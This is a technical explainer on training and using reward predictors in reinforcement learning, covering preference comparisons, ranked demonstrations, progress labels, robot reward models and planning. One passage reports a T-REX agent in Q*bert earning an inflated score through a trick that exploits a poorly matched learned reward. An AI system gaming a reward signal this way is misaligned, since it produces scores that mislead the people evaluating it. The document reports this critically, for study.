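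HL-Gauss, a related method, spreads the target over neighbouring bins in a bell curve, which covers about six bins in Farebrother and colleagues' default setting. The network therefore learns that nearby rewards are similar, whereas with two-hot targets it learns the bins mostly as unrelated categories.

Bamford and Lucas (2020), in *Neural Game Engine*, turned regression into classification by writing the reward as an eight-digit binary number. Their convolutional network learns grid-based games from pixels and predicts both the next screen and the reward. A separate reward branch keeps only the highest value in each final channel, so it works for levels of any size. It has 16 outputs, presumably two for each digit. Eight digits can represent whole numbers from 0 to 255 but not negative rewards, although Bamford and Lucas note that an extra sign digit would allow them.

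Bamford and Lucas measured reward accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of true positives the network finds. The lowest score over three runs was a perfect 1.0 in six of ten games, 0.99 in another, 0.85 in Aliens, which involves randomness, and 0.83 in Cook Me Pasta. In Clusters it was 0.0, even though rewards are fairly common and the network predicted the screens accurately. They could not explain this failure. They also didn't compare binary digits with regression, so the results show only that the encoding can work. An obvious weakness of the encoding is that 7 and 8 differ in four binary digits, while 0 and 128 differ in one.

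### Does classification beat regression?

The best evidence comes from value functions. Farebrother and colleagues trained agents on 60 Atari games and found that HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error. On simulated robot manipulation, its peak performance was 67% higher. A network that output bins but was trained with squared error on their average did no better than ordinary squared error, so the gain comes mainly from the cross-entropy loss. But two-hot targets did worse than squared error when the Atari agents learned from their own play.

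*Start Classifying* (2026) studies the value function used to train a language model on maths problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The model's average accuracy on five benchmarks was 18.74% with HL-Gauss, 17.55% with two-hot targets and 15.88% with squared error. Plain one-hot classes (14.86%) and a simple success-or-failure classifier (15.50%) did slightly worse than squared error. HL-Gauss also estimated the chance of success more accurately. *Start Classifying* states that squared error is statistically valid here, so the advantage of HL-Gauss lies in how well training works in practice.

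HL-Gauss did best in both studies, while simpler forms of classification had mixed results. But *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment on continuous control in which a method that predicts quantiles did better than HL-Gauss.

I would expect some of this advantage to disappear for reward predictors.

Farebrother and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of HL-Gauss over squared error to its handling of noisy or changing targets. A value function's targets change during training because they include its own estimates. Recorded rewards don't change, but they can be noisy. When they added random noise to the rewards in a fixed Atari dataset, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error.

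Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by changing only the loss of DreamerV3's reward predictor. On RoboDesk, the agent performed significantly worse with absolute error. Rewards were still difficult to predict with squared error and two-hot targets, and smoothing the rewards improved results with all three losses. The test covered one environment, with three runs per setting. The main reason to use two-hot targets for reward predictors is therefore that they can handle rewards of unknown scale.

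### Learning only the order: Rewarding DINO

Rewarding DINO, the robot reward model by Krack and colleagues, learns only the order of the simulator's rewards. Its loss takes two states with scores s₀ and s₁ and is

log(1 + exp(−y(s₀ − s₁)/τ)),

where y is 1 if the first state has the higher reward and −1 if the second does. The temperature τ, set to 2, controls how sharply the loss penalises mistakes. If the scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.31 when the order is right and 1.31 when it is wrong. (The same formula, under the name Bradley–Terry model, is standard for human comparisons.)

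Krack and colleagues chose ranks because the scale of a reward is usually arbitrary. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged, and different tasks use different scales. A ranking loss can combine these tasks without first matching their scales. It also works with success labels or the order of frames in a demonstration, so it suits cases where only the order is trustworthy.

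But an agent adds up rewards across states, so the order of individual states isn't enough to determine the best policy. Suppose three states have rewards of 0, 4 and 10. A route through the first and last totals 10, and a route that visits the middle state twice totals 8. Predicted rewards of 0, 6 and 10 keep the states in the same order but give the second route 12, so it wrongly looks better. If the recorded rewards have a meaningful scale, regression preserves their relative sizes, which ranking can lose.

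Krack and colleagues took their training data from 24 tasks in Meta-World+, a benchmark of simulated robot manipulation, and from a simulated version of their own cube-picking setup. The data contained 770 trajectories, 169,018 distinct steps and 809,886 images from several cameras. Expert demonstrations alone would have covered too few situations, so the researchers added random behaviour. They also made the expert policies act randomly after solving a task, then return to expert behaviour if the task became unsolved. Many steps were still near the start or the solution, so they removed near-duplicates with similar positions and rewards, which roughly halved the data. This form of balancing introduces little bias here because the simulator's rewards aren't random.

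On new trajectories from the training tasks, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when their rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. These figures use the best camera combination and prompt for each task. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should be easier to rank. Krack and colleagues attribute this to the switch to random behaviour after success. If an object slips from the gripper, the reward drops sharply while the image hardly changes, and the model can't identify the exact frame in which this happens.

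The model was also much better at ordering the steps of expert trajectories than those of random ones, where rewards stay low and differ little. This matters because an agent learning from scratch starts out acting almost randomly. Rewording the goal made almost no difference, but on a held-out task, closing a drawer, pairwise accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, close to guessing. Krack and colleagues attribute this drop to the simulator's reward for that task, which is mostly 0 or 1, while the model's scores change gradually. The ordering held up better on expert trajectories, where the rank correlation (1 for a perfect match) fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

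Finally, they trained policies from scratch on eight of the training tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The simulator still supplied a success signal, and the model added a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′, where φ is the model's score and γ is the discount factor. When the discounted bonuses are added up along a route, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving only the first and last. If φ depends on the full state, this cancellation guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best. It also avoids the problem with ranked scores described above. The guarantee doesn't strictly hold for a model that sees only images, because an image may not show the full state.

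Each run lasted at most a million steps, and a task counted as solved when the policy succeeded ten times in a row. The policies received the positions of the robot and objects directly, so only the reward model had to work from images. The success signal alone was enough for some tasks, such as closing a window. Most of the others needed either the simulator's dense reward or the model's bonus, and the assembly task was not solved with any of the rewards.

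## How is the network trained from human judgements?

When the environment records no reward, people have to supply the labels. If they score every frame, their scores tend to drift. A judge who gives a stumbling robot 4 out of 10 has to apply the same standard two hours later, and a second judge has to share that standard. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing two pieces of behaviour than when scoring them, especially on simulated robots.

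Christiano and colleagues also showed people clips rather than single frames. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per judgement grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers chose clips of 1 to 2 seconds, about the shortest length for which this was true. The network learned more per judgement from longer clips, but less per frame.

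For each pair of clips, the judge answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell", and the program discards the "can't tell" answers. Under the written instructions, the judge should choose the clip in which better things happen and ignore how the agent got into its situation. For example, an agent on its last life should not rank below one with three lives left for that reason alone. In the terms of the first section, the judge is assessing reward rather than value.

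A person typically took 3 to 5 seconds to make a judgement. Five thousand judgements took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari run cost about $25. But each judgement carries little information. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour.

### From a choice to a loss

The network scores single observations, while the label concerns two whole clips. To connect them, Christiano and colleagues assume that a judge's choice depends on the total reward in each clip. Let R̂₁ and R̂₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, gives each option a positive strength w and sets the probability of choosing the first option to w₁/(w₁ + w₂). With w = exp(R̂), which is positive for any sum, this becomes

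P = exp(R̂₁) / (exp(R̂₁) + exp(R̂₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R̂₁ − R̂₂))).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the sums. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. A gap of 1 in total predicted reward gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance of being preferred, equivalent to a gap of about 174 Elo points.

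Training looks for the network that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. If the answers are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ ln P + μ₂ ln(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The label (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the judge prefers the first clip, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for a tie.

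Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 1.2 in the first clip and 0.4 in the second. The difference is 0.8, so P = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.69. If the judge prefers the first clip, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the judge prefers the second, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05. In the example, this lowers the probability to 0.67 and raises the loss to 0.40. The adjustment has a much larger effect when a label strongly contradicts the network. If the judge picks a clip to which the network gave a 1% chance, the adjustment reduces the loss from 4.6 to 2.8 and the pull on the predictions from 0.99 to 0.15, so a single mistake can't change the network much. Half of the random answers would be wrong, which implies an error rate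 of 5%, at the low end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues later measured in their own human labels.

### How one label reaches every frame

The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each clip, so its gradient with respect to each prediction is the same for every frame in a clip. When the judge prefers the first clip, that gradient is −(1 − P) for each frame of the first clip and +(1 − P) for each frame of the second. In the example (without the allowance for errors), training pushes every prediction in the first clip up and every prediction in the second down, both with a strength of 0.31. An Atari clip has 25 time steps, so each judgement adjusts 50 predictions.

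Most of those 50 adjustments are individually unjustified. In a preferred Space Invaders clip, the agent may hit an enemy in one observation and do nothing useful in the other 24, yet training raises all 25 predictions. The network learns the difference because uneventful screens also appear in rejected clips, where training lowers their predicted reward. Over many comparisons, the increases and decreases for uneventful screens roughly cancel, while the increases for hits add up. This only works for events that occur separately. If an explosion follows every hit within the same clip, it is impossible to tell from the labels whether the judge liked the hit or the explosion, and the network may divide the reward between them.

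### What comparisons leave open

Adding 3 to every predicted reward adds 75 to both 25-step sums and leaves the difference unchanged. The loss therefore does not constrain the offset, and a predicted reward of 0 has no special meaning. This matters if the agent can end an episode early, because a constant added at every step favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative. If every episode has the same length, the constant adds the same amount to every policy's return and does no harm.

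The scale of the predictions is almost as unconstrained. Doubling all the predictions in the example gives sums of 2.4 and 0.8, which raises P to 0.83 and lowers the loss to 0.18 without changing which clip wins. If the judge never errs, the network could keep reducing the basic loss by making its outputs larger. If the judge is inconsistent, the scale settles where P matches how often the judge chooses each clip, so it reflects the judge's consistency and not the size of the true reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised the predictions to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in Atari and 1 on the robot tasks.

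The network can in principle learn the relative sizes of rewards, but this is hard. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The network can learn that 100 is far larger only from other pairs, such as one in which one 100-point event beats five 10-point events.

The lowest possible training loss on a tie is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is also the loss when a network gives both clips equal odds in a pair with a clear winner. In a game like Private Eye, where most clips contain no reward and many pairs are therefore ties, a loss near 0.69 may indicate a good fit. Ibarz and colleagues compare each game's loss with the lowest loss possible given its share of ties.

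### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. In the first, the agent played and trained on the predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from that play and sent them to a judge. The third trained the predictor on the judgements and sent the predictor's updated weights to the agent. No process waited for the others, so the reward changed while the agent was learning from it.

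The first clips come from an agent with random weights, since there is no sensible behaviour to judge yet. These clips supply 500 comparisons in Atari and a quarter of the total on the robot tasks. People are then asked for comparisons less often, at half the initial rate after 5 million frames in Atari. The Atari predictor trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, so old clips of clumsy play do not outweigh new ones.

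The predictor is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on its own random sample of the labels. The program normalises their outputs and averages them. It also uses their disagreement to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. It generates ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs and selects those for which the three predicted preferences vary most. If all three networks predict a 50% chance that the judge will prefer the first clip, the clips may be equally good, whereas predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% suggest that the judge's answer would help resolve the networks' disagreement.

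A network can easily memorise a few thousand labels, so the program sets aside 37% of each network's labels for validation and penalises large weights. It adjusts the penalty during training to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

Episode endings also revealed information in the standard robot tasks, where an episode ends when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty in the true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalty through the comparisons. They did the same for game endings in most of the Atari games.

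Most runs used a simulated judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. This made the runs cheap to repeat, but each result with human judges comes from a single run.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the predictor also rewards behaviour that usually leads to reward, which guides the agent earlier. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. The instructions for Ant told judges to prefer a robot standing upright, which usefully shaped the learned reward.

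The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels, were mixed:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were already enough to match or approach training on the true score.
- In Seaquest and Q\*bert, simulated labels eventually came close, but learning was slower. With human labels, the Q\*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout, the agents improved a lot but never caught up.
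- In Enduro, human labels beat the true score. Random play rarely overtakes a car, so the score gives a beginner almost nothing to learn from, while people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

In most games, human labels performed about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, often matching a run with 40% fewer simulated labels.

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time. In one test, they replaced comparisons with the true total reward of each clip and trained the network to predict it using squared error. A total contains more information than a comparison, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes regression difficult. In Atari, where clipping had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better across games. This is good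 evidence that comparisons can be useful even when exact rewards are available. But the test used plain squared error rather than the losses from the previous section that cope with an unknown scale, so it doesn't show that comparisons are better than regression in general.

With the same number of labels, single frames worked much worse than clips on the robot tasks. Choosing questions by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Collecting all the labels at the start also worked badly, which is covered in the later discussion of what agents do when the predictor is imperfect.

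### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons only give the network information about behaviour that the agent produces. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that presses random buttons almost never reaches a reward, so nearly every comparison is a tie. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this by starting from an expert game tester's demonstrations, with three to nine episodes per game.

The agent first learns to imitate the expert. It then plays, and the judge compares 500 pairs of clips from this early play. Training then continues for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent trains for 100,000 steps with a fixed predictor, the judge labels new clips, and the predictor trains again. The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons.

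Demonstrations can also produce labels without a judge. The program pairs each of the 1,000 clips from the first 500 comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as better. The resulting 1,000 labels are correct only as long as the expert plays better than the agent.

Ibarz and colleagues dropped the ensemble because choosing questions by disagreement did no better than choosing at random and slowed the predictor's updates. To prevent overfitting, they added noise to the images and a penalty on large predicted rewards.

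For the scores in the table, a simulated judge supplied all the comparisons. A dash means that the comparison with the 2017 method gives no figure for that game.

| Game | Comparisons only, 2017 (5,500) | Comparisons only, 2018 (6,800) | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | True score and demonstrations | Demonstrator's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
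| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

The main difference between the first two columns is the agent's algorithm. The Enduro score rises from 0 to 1,600, and the BeamRider score falls from 10,000 to 3,000. A game score therefore depends on both the predictor and the agent, and a poor score doesn't show which of them failed.

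Demonstrations helped most in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, training with comparisons alone made no progress. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, helped significantly. Overall, demonstrations roughly halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly.

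Comparisons also added a lot to imitation, and about 1,000 were enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, the clearest exception, comparisons lowered performance unless the automatic labels were included.

The agent trained on the true score still won in seven games, but it received the score at every step, while the 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the other agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%. The gap is widest in Seaquest because the agent trained on comparisons never learned to bring its submarine up for air. The penalty for running out of air was smaller than the reward for the extra shooting time, and the comparisons didn't show how much more valuable rescuing divers was than shooting enemies.

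Human judges produced better results than the simulated judge in BeamRider, clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and similar results in most other games. Some of the difference comes from random mistakes and some from judges who wanted something other than the score, which a later section discusses.

Ibarz and colleagues also list ideas that didn't work. Copying weights from the policy to the predictor destabilised training, just as sharing them did. A method for learning from the millions of unlabelled frames helped little and increased instability. Asking the judge to compare two demonstration clips made no difference. Gradually phasing out the pressure to imitate helped in Enduro but hurt in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

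### Success labels

A success classifier needs only a yes-or-no label for each image. Its loss is −ln p for an image that shows success and −ln(1 − p) for one that doesn't, where p is the predicted probability of success. This loss has the same form as the comparison loss, but uses the network's output for one image instead of the difference in predicted reward between two clips.

Developers often take the labels from the recordings. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train a success output on robot videos by labelling the last frame of a successful attempt 1 and every earlier frame 0. With eight frames per video, this gives seven negatives for each positive, so they reweight the two classes. A worse problem is that operators often keep recording after the task is finished, so frames that show a completed task are labelled as failures. Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings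 from each data source to find where the task ended.

Yes-or-no labels may also be harder to learn from than graded ones. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained vision-language models to judge whole episodes of three simulated robot tasks. Agents learned significantly more slowly from a learned success label than from a learned progress score, and continuous and five-level scores worked about equally well. The simulator's own success signal worked well, so the problem was in learning the label, not in rewarding success alone.

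### Ranked demonstrations

A program can turn a person's ranking of a few whole demonstrations into thousands of comparisons. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced this method as T-REX. For each Atari game, T-REX starts with 12 demonstrations from partly trained agents, ranked from worst to best, which form 66 pairs. From these it cuts random pairs of sub-clips, 6,000 in most games, with each sub-clip 50 to 100 observations long. In each pair, it labels the sub-clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better. It then trains nearly the same convolutional network as in 2017 with the Bradley–Terry loss.

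Many of these labels are wrong, because a dull stretch of a good game can be paired with a lucky moment from a bad one. T-REX reduces the error by starting the better demonstration's sub-clip no earlier in the game than the worse one's. This also trains the network to predict more reward for later stages of a game.

The aim is to train an agent that outperforms the demonstrator. Imitation copies the demonstrator's mistakes, whereas a predictor that has learned what makes one playthrough better than another may assign a higher reward to a playthrough better than any in its training data. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, scoring 221 against 32 in Breakout and 587 against 84 in Enduro. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 against 13,235. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate the agent's typical performance.

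The most striking score, 32,346 in Q\*bert when the best demonstration scored 800, is weak evidence for the method. The predicted reward matched the true score poorly, and the agent had found a way to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly, a trick that no demonstration contained.

Human rankings were noisy. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk compared pairs of demonstrations, and each pair received six answers. The majority answer was right in 63% to 88% of cases, depending on the game. The agent still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Human rankings may be unnecessary when the demonstrator is still learning the task. On simulated robots, T-REX worked about as well in most tests when it was trained on rankings that placed later attempts above earlier ones.

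### Progress through a video

A video of someone completing a task already contains a rough reward label, which is how far through the video each frame comes. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, give the network three frames: a starting frame i, a goal frame g and a frame j in between. The label is

δ = |j − i| / |g − i|.

If the start is frame 100, the goal is frame 300 and the current image is frame 160, the label is 60/200 = 0.3, which requires no human judgement.

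The label is only approximately right, because people pause, repeat actions and move the camera. PROGRESSOR therefore outputs the average and width of a bell curve. Its reward is the average minus a penalty that grows with the width, so the reward is lower when the prediction is uncertain. The method doesn't suit tasks with repeated motions, such as walking, where the same image occurs at many stages.

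PROGRESSOR is the closest of these recent models to the networks of the previous sections. It uses a ResNet-34, a convolutional network, followed by a few fully connected layers, and has around 23 million parameters. For its tests on a physical robot, it was trained on about 1.29 million frames of first-person kitchen videos from EPIC-KITCHENS. In some training examples, the middle frame comes from an unrelated video and the label is −1.

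A network trained only on successful videos has no examples of failure, but an agent fails most of the time early in its training. Ayalew and colleagues therefore keep training the network while the agent learns in simulation. For the agent's own images, the target is 0.9 times the network's current prediction of progress, while continued training on expert videos keeps the predictions for those videos high. This "push-back" helped considerably on hard tasks such as opening a door. On an easy reaching task, returns fell as training went on, probably because the agent was already succeeding and the push-back kept lowering its predicted progress. *ProgAgent* (2026) trains on the same kind of frame triplets, but pushes its predictions on the agent's images towards zero progress and high uncertainty.

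### Manufacturing failures: RoboReward and Robometer

For the larger robot reward models of 2026, researchers address the shortage of failures when they build the training data. RoboReward takes a video and a written instruction and scores the finished attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect). Most of its training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations, nearly all of them successful. Lee and colleagues created failures by changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves a 5 if that was the instruction, a partial score for "put the pepper on the shelf" and a 1 for "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short, and used another model to reject examples whose label didn't fit. Human scores came from RoboArena, a set of real robot trials that includes natural failures.

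Lee and colleagues used the resulting 45,072 training examples to fine-tune two versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, leaving the part that processes images unchanged. On their test set, the larger version was off by 0.67 points on average, compared with 0.89 before fine-tuning and 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from 2025. People checked the test labels, but many of the test examples were generated in the same way as the training examples, which favours the fine-tuned models. On the RoboArena trials alone, fine-tuning reduced the average error by less, from 0.85 to 0.77.

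The manufactured failures account for most of the gain. Training the 4-billion-parameter version without them raised its average error from 0.85 to 1.45. Its error on RoboArena barely changed, so the model learned little about other types of robot from one type's natural failures.

The five-level score is coarse for a reward. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) smooths it by averaging the five levels, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and rescaling the result to between 0 and 1.

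Robometer also builds on Qwen3-VL, in the 4-billion-parameter size, but rates every frame. Its dataset has more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, as well as human videos and many failures. A failed attempt has no clear progress label, because the robot may get halfway, drop the object and start again. It is still obviously worse than a success. Liang and colleagues therefore train on three losses added together:

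1. The progress loss applies to successful videos and uses the same t/T idea as PROGRESSOR. It divides progress into ten bins and trains with two-hot targets, as described in the previous section.
2. The preference loss asks which of two videos carries out the instruction better.
3. The success loss is the last-frame classifier described above.

The video pairs for the preference loss need no new human judgements. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task, while others contain videos of two different tasks with a single instruction. A third kind includes a successful video with part of it played backwards, as in ReWiND. Both videos in a pair always have eight frames, because otherwise the model could use length as a clue to quality.

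The 2017 preference loss used the predicted rewards themselves, summed over each clip, to predict which clip was preferred. In Robometer, a separate output takes both videos and predicts which one is preferred, so the comparisons affect the progress score only through the layers that the preference and progress outputs share.

Training on preferences still affects the progress scores. Liang and colleagues tested three versions on 976 new recordings, measuring how well the final progress scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance). The version trained with the progress loss alone scored 0.31. Adding preferences without any real failures raised this to 0.54, and including real failures raised it to 0.64. On successful videos, all three versions tracked progress almost equally well, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, so a test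 on those videos alone would not have shown the improvement.

Pretraining mattered even more. When Liang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-VL with a 500-million-parameter transformer and trained it on the same data, the ordering score fell to 0.01. That score measures how well the model judges unfamiliar robots in unfamiliar rooms. Judging one robot on one task with one camera is much easier, and a small convolutional network may still be enough for it.

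## How does a predicted reward guide behaviour?

The most common way to use a reward predictor is to replace the environment's reward with its output and leave the rest of the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. An agent can also use the predictor to compare actions before taking them, or to learn faster from some other reward. Because the predictor is differentiable, its gradient can also be used to change an image so that its predicted reward goes up.

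### Training on predicted reward

In the basic loop, the agent acts, the predictor r̂ scores the observation, and the learning algorithm uses that score to update the agent. Christiano and colleagues point out that once r̂ has supplied the rewards, the rest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Two families of algorithm use the score differently.

Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Suppose the estimate for pressing "right" on some screen is 1.0. The agent presses it, the predictor outputs 0.05, and the best action on the next screen has an estimated value of 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.99,

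target = 0.05 + 0.99 × 1.2 = 1.238

error = 1.238 − 1.0 = 0.238.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for "right" rises from 1.0 to 1.0238. The agent then chooses the action with the highest estimate, except when it occasionally acts at random to explore.

The predictor directly supplies 0.05 of that target. The other 1.188 comes from the agent's own estimate, which it built from earlier predicted rewards, so small errors add up. If the predictor outputs 0.01 too much at every step, the estimated return is too high by 0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 1. This does no harm if every course of action gets the same excess, but if only one does, the agent learns to prefer it.

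A policy-gradient method changes the probabilities of the actions directly:

change in weights = learning rate × A × gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to the action it took, and A, the advantage, measures how much better things went than expected. The temporal-difference error is a common estimate of A. If the value function gives 1.0 for this screen and 1.2 for the next, A is again 0.238. Take the simplest possible policy, with two buttons and one adjustable score for each, and suppose the agent pressed a button that had a probability of 0.60. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises that probability to about 0.605. If the predictor had output −0.30 instead of 0.05, A would have been −0.112 and the probability would have fallen.

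In Q-learning, the predicted reward r̂ becomes part of a stored estimate of how good an action is. In policy gradient methods, r̂ determines the direction and size of the update to the policy's weights, but the policy itself does not store it.

### Scale, and a reward that moves

Comparisons don't determine the scale of r̂, so Ibarz and colleagues rescale it every 100,000 agent steps to a standard deviation of 0.05. They chose this value by experiment and say that it matters for stability. Multiplying all the rewards by 20 would leave the best policy unchanged but make the errors and gradients 20 times larger, while other parts of the loss stayed the same size. For example, their agent's loss includes a term that keeps the value of each demonstrated action above the alternatives by a fixed margin, which would have much less effect if the action values grew twentyfold.

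Changes to the predictor during training cause a harder problem. In a game that stays on one screen, if the predictor outputs 0.05 at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the value of that screen is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. If the predictor is then retrained on new labels and outputs 0.02, the correct value falls to 2, but the agent's estimate is still 5. Its next temporal-difference error is 0.02 + 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.03, so every action looks worse than expected, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent needs about 700 updates to halve the gap, and by then the predictor may have changed again.

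Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient methods because these had already worked on problems with changing rewards. They kept each algorithm's standard settings, except that on the robot tasks they adjusted the bonus for acting randomly. The algorithm they used there normally relies on small policy updates to keep the agent exploring, but if the reward changes after the policy has settled on one behaviour, small updates may not be enough to make the agent try others.

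Ibarz and colleagues used Q-learning anyway. It learns from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent samples repeatedly. A standard buffer records the reward with each step, but theirs omits it, and the current predictor scores each step again whenever the algorithm samples it. Otherwise the buffer would contain scores from many versions of the predictor, and the same screen could have several different rewards. Rescoring requires an extra pass through a small network, and the value estimates still lag behind the predictor, as in the example above. The buffer also samples steps with large errors more often, but it recalculates those errors only when it adds or samples a step, so some priorities reflect an old predictor.

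The demonstrations also need rewards, so once the predictor has trained on the first comparisons, the agent trains on the demonstrations a second time, now using the predicted reward r̂.

### Comparing actions before taking them

If the predictor receives an action as well as an image, an agent can predict the reward for each available action and take the best one. Moses and colleagues did this with the simulated sliders and doors described earlier, where the reward is how far the object moves. A push has continuous settings, such as its angle and distance, so the program can't score every possibility. It scores a coarse sample, improves the best few by numerical optimisation, and picks the push with the highest predicted reward.

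The obvious weakness is that a wrong prediction leads to the same wrong push every time. Moses and colleagues therefore let the robot learn from its failures on the object in front of it. A second model, a Gaussian process, estimates how far the network's prediction is off for each push, on the assumption that similar pushes have similar errors. The robot chooses the push with the highest

network's prediction + estimated correction + bonus for uncertainty.

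Suppose the network predicts 20 cm of movement for push A and 15 cm for a very different push B. The robot tries A, and the door moves 2 cm. The correction for A and similar pushes becomes strongly negative, so the robot tries B next.

They tested this on 50 new sliders and 50 new doors, and counted the attempts until the robot got at least 95% of the possible movement. The robot needed fewer attempts when the network had trained on more objects, and with a well-trained network it often needed no experimentation. A badly trained network could be worse than none, because the robot first tried the pushes that the network wrongly favoured. Even with a poor network, ten corrected attempts usually gave good results, but trusting the network's top choice did not.

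This works because a single push is enough to get the reward. With a latched gate, the first action brings no reward and only makes the second possible, so the agent has to consider later rewards as well as the immediate one.

### Planning through imagined futures

To look ahead, an agent needs a world model that predicts what each action will lead to. It can then score a sequence of H actions by adding up the predicted rewards along the way, plus a value estimate for wherever the sequence ends:

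score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + … + γᴴ V(final state).

*A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* tested the components needed for this in 2016. Its convolutional network compresses four Atari frames, combines the result with the chosen action, and outputs both the next frame and the next reward. To predict further ahead, the network takes its own predicted frame as input and repeats the process. A network trained only to predict frames might ignore a tiny object that is worth points, and training it to predict reward as well makes it more likely to retain information about such objects.

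In five games, the network predicted total reward well for up to about 200 frames, or roughly 50 decisions. It did best on Freeway and Q\*bert. On Seaquest, its predictions had deteriorated by about 100 frames. Submarines and divers enter that game at random, so the imagined game soon contains different ones from the real game. The test replays actions recorded in the real game, so shots aimed at real submarines hit nothing in the imagined game, and the network underestimates the score. No agent used the network to plan in this test.

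*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, which plans without predicting future frames. One network compresses the screen into a hidden state, and a second takes a hidden state and an action and outputs the next hidden state and a reward. The hidden states only have to contain enough information to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices. Before each move in an Atari game, MuZero runs 50 simulations. Each one follows a promising branch of imagined actions, extends it by one step, and passes the predicted rewards and the value at the end back up the branch. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of a human tester, after subtracting the score for random play from both.

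Errors in a learned model compound, because each imagined step starts from the previous one. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues trained versions of MuZero that could turn hidden states back into images. They found that the imagined states become less accurate over longer simulations, but that planning still works because the search can correct for errors. Marlos Machado notes in lecture slides that making a new plan at every step also helps an agent cope with an inaccurate model, because the agent carries out only the first action of each plan before observing the real environment again.

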